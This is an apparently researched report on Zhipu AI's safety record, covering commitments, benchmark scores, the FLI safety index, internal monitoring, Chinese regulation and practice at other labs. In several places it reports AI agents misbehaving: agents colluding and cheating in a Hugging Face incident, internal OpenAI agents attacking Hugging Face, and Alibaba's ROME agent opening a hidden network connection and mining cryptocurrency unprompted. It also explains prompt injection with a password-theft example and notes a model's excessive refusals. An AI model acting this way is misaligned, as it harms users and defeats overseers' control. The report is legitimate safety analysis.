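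The essay was easy to read that way because Amodei also asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Zhipu already needs workarounds for American export rules, and the plan would further limit its computing whether or not China ever joined an agreement.

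Commercial interest can explain why a company that is ahead would like everyone to slow down, and also why one that is behind, and has just raised $5 billion to catch up, would prefer to leave safety until later. These motives don't show who is right. The METR investigation is better evidence because OpenAI did not pay for it and it does not depend on Amodei's word.

Governments at first showed little interest. On 14 September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and China's foreign ministry rejected the American discussion the same day. Later, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 20 November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's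 record of their meeting gives few details. Neither step slows AI development, but both make it harder to claim that cooperation is impossible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by then.

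### More safety work without a race

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and now an investor, took a position close to Amodei's without defending American companies. In an interview Yicai published on 29 September, Zhang argued for putting more energy and money into testing whether models are reliable and secure, rather than into expanding what they can do. "This is what we should start doing today," Zhang said, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

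Zhang's main point about the Hugging Face incident was that nobody had designed the model to do harm. Zhang compared AI with nuclear power, where most research funding now goes to safety to prevent another Chernobyl. The comparison supports spending more on AI safety, but it is also a warning, because the nuclear industry learned much of this from an accident. Zhang thinks AI will be harder to control than nuclear technology. Satellites and seismometers can detect nuclear facilities and tests, but AI models are software, and many companies with commercial priorities are building them.

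Zhang accepts that if one country pauses, another may catch up, but argues that national interests must give way when humanity's survival is at risk. This directly answers the premise about followers, but it depends on cross-border supervision, which Zhang also calls for and which does not yet exist.

Other Chinese experts reject a slowdown without arguing that safety can wait. Gao Wen, a government adviser who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". But *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao also wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy has argued that people should build stronger defences against AI instead of weakening it. Huang has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development,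 but doubts this will happen. Logogram observes that the academy itself has produced little safety research.

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, makes a more sceptical argument. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that people construct stories about AI risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. American talk of existential risk from frontier models, for instance, presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong adds that Europe, China and individual companies also define risk in ways that suit their own strengths.

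Dong wrote this ten months before the Hugging Face incident, which gave researchers thousands of messages to examine. They can now use those messages, rather than a story, to show that agents can collude and cheat. The incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction, and Dong's criticism still applies to claims about that. But Dong does not conclude that safety can wait, and calls solid research and practical safeguards essential however people define the risks. Dong also lists the definition of AGI among the questions on which countries and companies compete for advantage, so a developer that promises to put safety first after AGI has an interest in how people define it.

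## What Zhipu does about safety in practice

Zhipu first promised to set limits on its own models in May 2024, two years before Tang's letter. At a summit in Seoul, it and 15 other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

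Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure and address severe risks from its models. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company has to say at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable and how it will keep the risk below that threshold. If it can't keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

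A company might, for example, set the threshold at the ability to guide someone with basic training in biology through making a dangerous virus. It would then test every new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would have to add safeguards that work or withhold the model. Without a written threshold, the company would have to decide what counts as too dangerous just when it was most eager to launch.

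The French summit took place in February 2025. Zhipu acknowledged in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that it still had no published framework. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades nine AI companies on safety. Evidence collection for the index ended on 3 June 2026, when Zhipu was almost 16 months late. The French developer Mistral, another Seoul signatory, had not published a framework either.

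Zhipu made a second set of promises in China in December 2024, when it signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* along with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and others. The Carnegie Endowment found the two texts similar. In both, companies agree to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), be open about what the models can do, and set up internal safety structures. In the Chinese text, they also agree to study the risks of new applications such as agents, including "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings with the public.

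A published framework doesn't guarantee restraint. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. But outsiders noticed these changes because they could compare the old text with the new one, which they can't do with Zhipu.

Zhipu says it has an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published the plan because the field is developing rapidly and the solutions are still very uncertain. That is a poor reason to keep the plan secret, because Zhipu could publish it and call it provisional. Google DeepMind works under the same uncertainty and has published several versions of its safety framework, most recently version 3.1 in April 2026.

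### What Zhipu reports about its own tests

Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes the training of agents on long tasks and the work of adapting the model to seven makes of Chinese chip. It gives much less information about danger. The Future of Life Institute looked in Zhipu's material on GLM-5 for tests in five areas:

| Area | What a test would look for | What Zhipu published about GLM-5 |
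|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help with making weapons | No details of any test |
| Cybersecurity | Ability to find and exploit security flaws | 43.2% on CyberGym, as a measure of ability |
| AI research | Ability to speed up or automate AI development | Nothing |
| Scheming | Deceiving people or evading their control | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Changing people's beliefs by unfair means | Nothing |

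In CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. The full set has 1,507 tasks, so a score of 43.2% would mean about 650 successes. Zhipu presented this as an achievement, and it is one for customers who want secure code. But attackers can use the same skill, and Zhipu did not say at what score the model would need extra safeguards.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 show what Zhipu could have reported. In one test, OpenAI asked the model three questions about what had gone wrong in each of 52 laboratory procedures. Twelve scientists with doctorates had answered the same questions, so readers can compare the model with people who do the work. The 80th percentile score among the scientists was 36.4%. OpenAI also gave outside testers a version with fewer refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

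That precaution matters even more for Zhipu because anyone can download its models' weights and retrain them not to refuse. Testing a version that still refuses therefore shows little about what a determined user could get out of the model. The Future of Life Institute found no description in Zhipu's report of how the company draws out GLM-5's full abilities.

Zhipu told the institute that the released version of GLM-5 had gone through its final safety evaluations. It also said that before release it had trained a version of its flagship to excel at potentially dangerous tasks, to see what the model could be made to do. The only area it named for this was deceptive alignment and autonomy (a model's ability to hide its aims and act on its own), and it gave no results. It confirmed that no independent organisation tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5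 to the American and British government institutes and several private evaluators, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 to the British institute.

On some measures Zhipu is no worse than the leaders. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations, and none ran a trial of its current flagship comparing people who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help to people who attempt it without.

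The institute's evidence predates the release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it doesn't cover the safety evaluation that Zhipu promised in August, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

### How GLM-5.1 did in outside tests

Outsiders can test a GLM model without Zhipu's permission once it is public. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute collected results for GLM-5.1 from Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The table compares these results with those for two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7.

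| Test | Better score | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek | Mistral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: refusing requests that break laws or company policies | Higher | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| HELM Safety: five tests of harmful and biased answers | Higher | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Virology: answering hazardous expert questions | Lower | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 42.3 |
| Agent Red Teaming: giving in to attacks on agents | Lower | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 44.5 |
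| MASK: lying under pressure | Lower | 15.8 | 32.6 | 58.6 | 17.1 |

GLM-5.1 had the best AIR-Bench score of the eight models tested, ahead of GPT-5.5 on 0.93. The benchmark has 5,694 requests in 314 categories, including fraud, surveillance, defamation and sexual material involving children. A model scores well by recognising and refusing forbidden requests.

Yet the same model answered nearly all of the hazardous virology questions, which experts had selected from a larger set because the answers could help someone do serious harm. The model probably treated them differently because they don't look forbidden. A request to write a threatening letter is obviously improper, while a question about why a virus culture keeps failing could come from any laboratory. To make a model refuse the dangerous questions, a developer has to train it on that subject or put a specialised filter in front of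 it.

GLM-5.1's result was not unusual. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen scored 99.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 84. Only Claude and xAI's Grok refused more than half of the questions. But Google can still add a filter to its service, which Zhipu can't do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.1.

The result for agents is more worrying for Zhipu's plans. The test includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. An agent asked to summarise the page might find a line telling it to send its user's passwords to a stranger. GLM-5.1 resisted such attacks better than the other open-weight models but much worse than Claude or GPT-5.5. Zhipu wants large groups of agents to work around the clock, and one agent that obeys a planted instruction could pass it on to the others.

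GLM-5.1 did very well on honesty. Only GPT-5.5 scored higher on MASK, which measures whether a model states what it believes even when someone presses it to say something else.

Single scores from these tests can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro got zero on HELM Safety's social bias test, probably because the grading program did not accept the format of its answers. GLM-5.1 got full marks on that test but only 0.46 on XSTest, by far the lowest score of the eight models. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so GLM-5.1 may refuse too often. That would have raised its score on AIR-Bench, where models should refuse every request.

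### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a D− in July 2026. Its score was 0.88, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, which placed it fifth of nine companies, just ahead of Alibaba on 0.87. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) contains Zhipu's earlier grades.

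| Area | Zhipu, December 2025 | Zhipu, July 2026 | DeepSeek, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | C− | D | D− | B+ |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

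"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. Even Anthropic got a D+ in this category, though according to the report, the three leading companies do more research than the rest.

Zhipu's overall grade may have fallen because the grading changed rather than because its conduct got worse. All three Chinese companies fell to an F in risk assessment at the same time, which suggests that the panel had become stricter. The panel had also gained a member, and the institute had added two indicators on harms and military use. In governance, some reviewers found too little evidence about Zhipu to judge, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

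The grades reflect disclosure as well as safety. The experts had to rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but says nothing would look much like one that doesn't test. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to endorse that call. It is fair, though, to mark Zhipu down for the missing framework, because it had promised to publish one.

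Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But they attributed its rating largely to China's rules rather than to the company's own leadership, and recommended that it move beyond "passive deference to regulation".

### Controls inside the company

Zhipu's survey answers describe more safeguards than its public documents do. When its own staff use its most advanced models widely, Zhipu says that it:

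- filters for misuse, including misuse in biology and hacking;
- records everything that goes into and comes out of the models, and keeps the records for at least 30 days;
- analyses all of these exchanges for abnormal activity, including attempts by a model to act in the outside world;
- monitors output live and automatically edits or replaces anything suspicious.

Zhipu also says it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, has tested this in the past year and has held a full emergency drill. It says it has a named person in charge of incidents, a round-the-clock duty roster and set contacts in government.

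If the answers are accurate, Zhipu is doing a good deal of the ordinary engineering that today's agents need. But the Future of Life Institute could not check the answers and found no public plan describing the monitoring. The 12-hour rollback also works only on servers Zhipu controls.

Zhipu applies less strict requirements to models it uses internally than to those it releases, for risks including scheming, hacking and AI research. This is a weak point for a company that plans to have its models train their successors, because most of that work would happen internally, before any release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in an internal test.

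In its answers, Zhipu named one safety team, the Safety Center, with "10+" technical employees. The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and building classifiers that recognise harmful text. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term research. Its staffing before July therefore fit the argument Tang reportedly made in September better than it fit his letter.

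### The interpretability pledge

Zhipu had done almost no research on explaining how models work when Tang promised ten billion for it. The Future of Life Institute counted each company's papers that could help prevent extreme risks, including work on interpretability, oversight and dangerous abilities. From 2023 to the end of May 2026, it found none by Zhipu, DeepSeek, xAI or Mistral, compared with 46 by Anthropic, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI, 9 by Meta and 4 by Alibaba.

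The count leaves out papers on hallucination and on improving abilities, and it may miss work that Tang's colleagues published from Tsinghua. It also ends six weeks before the pledge, so it can't show whether Zhipu has kept it, but it gives a baseline for judging that later.

Even a small part of the money would be easy to notice. If a researcher costs 2 million yuan a year, including computing, 1% of ten billion yuan would pay for 50 researchers for a year, several times the size of the Safety Center as Zhipu described it. A team of that size would normally hire openly and publish within a year or two. Spending on computing would be harder to see, because Zhipu reports research spending as a single figure and could count the same chips towards both interpretability and training.

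Zhipu helps outside interpretability research by publishing its models' weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't do for their best models. But it has no known programme of grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers, so they must pay for the expensive hardware this research needs themselves.

### What Chinese law requires

Much of what Zhipu does about safety is compulsory. Since 2023 China's rules on generative AI have required companies that offer such services to the public to register their algorithms and assess the security of a service before launch. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content and protection of users' data. The Future of Life Institute sorted the rules by legal force:

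| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Security assessment, registration, users' data | Binding |
| Labelling measures and standard (2025) | Marks on AI-generated content | Binding |
| Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654 (2025) | How to carry out the security assessment | Voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Testing for many risks, including weapons and loss of control | Guidance |
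| Shanghai standard on testing models | Malware, weapons, deception, self-replication | Draft |

Officials can fine a company that breaks the binding rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, depending on the law. They can also suspend its service, remove its app from stores or revoke its licence. Zhipu could easily afford a fine of 50 million yuan, which is about 0.15% of what it raised in September, but losing permission to operate would be disastrous.

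These rules mostly control content. The security assessment tests whether a service will produce text that the law forbids, which in China includes politically sensitive material. Labelling helps people recognise what a machine wrote or drew. A label can be visible, or data inside a file that records which service made it and gives the content a unique number. The law requires Zhipu to do more labelling than some American rivals do. The institute found no evidence that Anthropic watermarks text, and OpenAI has developed a method but not put it into use.

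A model could pass all these checks and still be able to help with a catastrophe. If a user asked for step-by-step help with a fault in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus, the answer would contain no forbidden opinion, and labelling it as AI-written would not stop an attack. GLM-5.1's results fit this pattern. It scored very high for refusing recognisable violations and very poorly for hazardous virology.

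According to the Future of Life Institute, China had no binding national rule or standard on frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most capable models, when the institute prepared the July index. The closest equivalents were guidance and drafts. The governance framework recommends regular testing for loss of control and warns about knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The Shanghai draft lists several dangerous abilities but requires a specific evaluation only for help with cyberattacks. Shenzhen has a binding rule requiring advance assessment of high-risk applications, but it doesn't apply to GLM, which comes from Beijing.

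Guidance can still affect what companies do. Chinese developers often prepare for rules before they take effect, and they can lose subsidies or goodwill if they ignore official policy. The institute suggests this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones. The explanation fits Zhipu less well, because Zhipu made a voluntary commitment in Seoul and then missed the deadline.

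Open weights leave another gap, because the 2023 measures apply to services for the public in China. Someone abroad who downloads GLM gets whatever refusals Zhipu trained into it, but none of the filters, labels or records that Zhipu's own service has. The limits on foreign access that officials were considering in July would change who can get the weights, but would not require anyone to test what the model can do.

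Privacy is a separate matter. In 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity centre said Zhipu's chatbot app, Qingyan, collected more information than users had agreed to. By default, Zhipu also trains on what users type, as do most of its competitors. The data-retention option of September 2026 protects customers' information, which matters to businesses that send their code to an API. But it doesn't make the model less able to help an attacker, and keeping fewer records can make misuse harder to investigate.

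### What other open-weight developers do

OpenAI has shown how a developer can test an open model before giving up control of it. Its best models are closed, but it has published the weights of a smaller family called gpt-oss. To find out what a capable attacker could turn gpt-oss into, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, then published the results. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, reasoning that outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have. By the same reasoning, Zhipu needs this kind of test for every flagship it releases. Zhipu says it has done one for deception and autonomy, but it did not report one for biology or hacking, and it had published no such study by the end of May 2026.

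Moonshot instead tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking cyberattack material out of its training data, The Next Web reported in October. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The method suits open-weight models because users who disable a model's refusals still can't recover knowledge it never learned. But an attacker could supply some of the missing material through further training.

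Alibaba, which keeps the weights of its best model private but publishes others, set a good example by reporting a problem with one of its agents, ROME. During a training run, ROME opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's network to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The researchers learned of this from a firewall alert and later described it in a paper. The index's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly. Zhipu trains agents in a similar way, so outsiders would learn more from an account of what its own monitoring has caught than from a list of its safeguards.

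DeepSeek and Mistral have done less than Zhipu by most of these measures. Like Zhipu, they release the full weights of their best models with no protection against retraining. Neither answered the survey, and both received an F overall. DeepSeek does publish some versions of its models saved partway through training, which helps researchers study how an ability or a fault develops.

Zhipu therefore does more than its closest open-weight competitors in some respects, but Moonshot and OpenAI have each gone further with one precaution suited to weights that nobody can withdraw after release. Neither precaution would require Zhipu to stop developing models. Retraining a copy of a model to look for dangerous abilities costs far less than training the original, and Zhipu could extend its tests to biology and hacking during a delay like the one before it published GLM-5.3's weights.
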